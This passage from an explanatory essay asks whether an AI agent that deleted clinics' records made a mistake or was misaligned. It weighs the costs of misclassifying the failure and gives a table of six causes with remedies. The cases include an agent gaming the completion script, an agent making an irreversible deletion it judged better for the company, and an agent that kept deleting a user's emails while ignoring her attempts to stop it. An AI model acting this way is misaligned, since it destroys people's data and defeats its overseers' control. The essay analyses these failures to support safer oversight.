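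### The cost of sorting wrongly

If the company treats version 4 of the deleted folder case as a mistake, it may upgrade the agent and, once the new one does well on tests of reading notes, give it access to more servers. The agent would then be better at satisfying the script and able to delete more records. If the company treats version 1 as misalignment, it may suspend a useful agent and pay for an investigation of its motives without supplying the information the agent needed.

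The company can weigh these costs without being sure which kind of failure it has. Let q be the probability that the agent had a wrong aim, A the cost of treating a wrong aim as a mistake, and M the cost of treating a mistake as a wrong aim. It is cheaper on average to treat the failure as misalignment if:

q × A > (1 − q) × M, which means q > M / (A + M)

If A is 50 times M, as it might be for an agent that runs a power grid, a probability of 2% is enough. If the costs are equal, the probability has to be above 50%.

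If dramatic reports of scheming repeatedly turn out to describe confused models, people may also stop believing warnings, including correct ones. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. It argues that concerned researchers may over-interpret what models do as "rogue" behaviour, and that the press often reports such claims with great fanfare. The paper does not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

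Some precautions help whichever kind of failure it is. Kendiukhov mentions a director of alignment at Meta whose AI agent began deleting her emails and ignored her attempts to stop it, so that she had to run to her computer. A reliable way to stop it remotely would have helped whatever the cause. Similarly, a backup would have saved the clinics' records in all six versions of the deleted folder, provided the agent couldn't delete the backup too. To prevent a repeat, the company would still have to address the cause:

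| Version | Remedy for the cause |
|---|---|
| 1. Nothing showed that the folder was in use | Tell the agent which folders people use |
| 2. It did not open the note | Train or instruct it to read nearby notes |
| 3. It suspected, and did not ask | Make questions easy and reward good ones |
| 4. It wanted the task to count as done | Change the script, and test whether the agent games other measures |
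| 5. It judged deletion better for the company | Require approval for irreversible actions, and train it to accept this |
| 6. It wrote the wrong name | Check each deletion automatically against its list of folders to keep |

Remedies for different mistakes differ from one another as much as they differ from remedies for misalignment, and biased loan scoring shows that ordinary testing can deal with some misalignment. The most important consideration in choosing a remedy is whether the system would try to defeat it. If it would, passing more tests is poor evidence of safety, and greater capability may make the system more dangerous. Developers can anticipate this only if they ask what the system is trying to do, so the distinction is worth keeping even though many failures are hard to classify.
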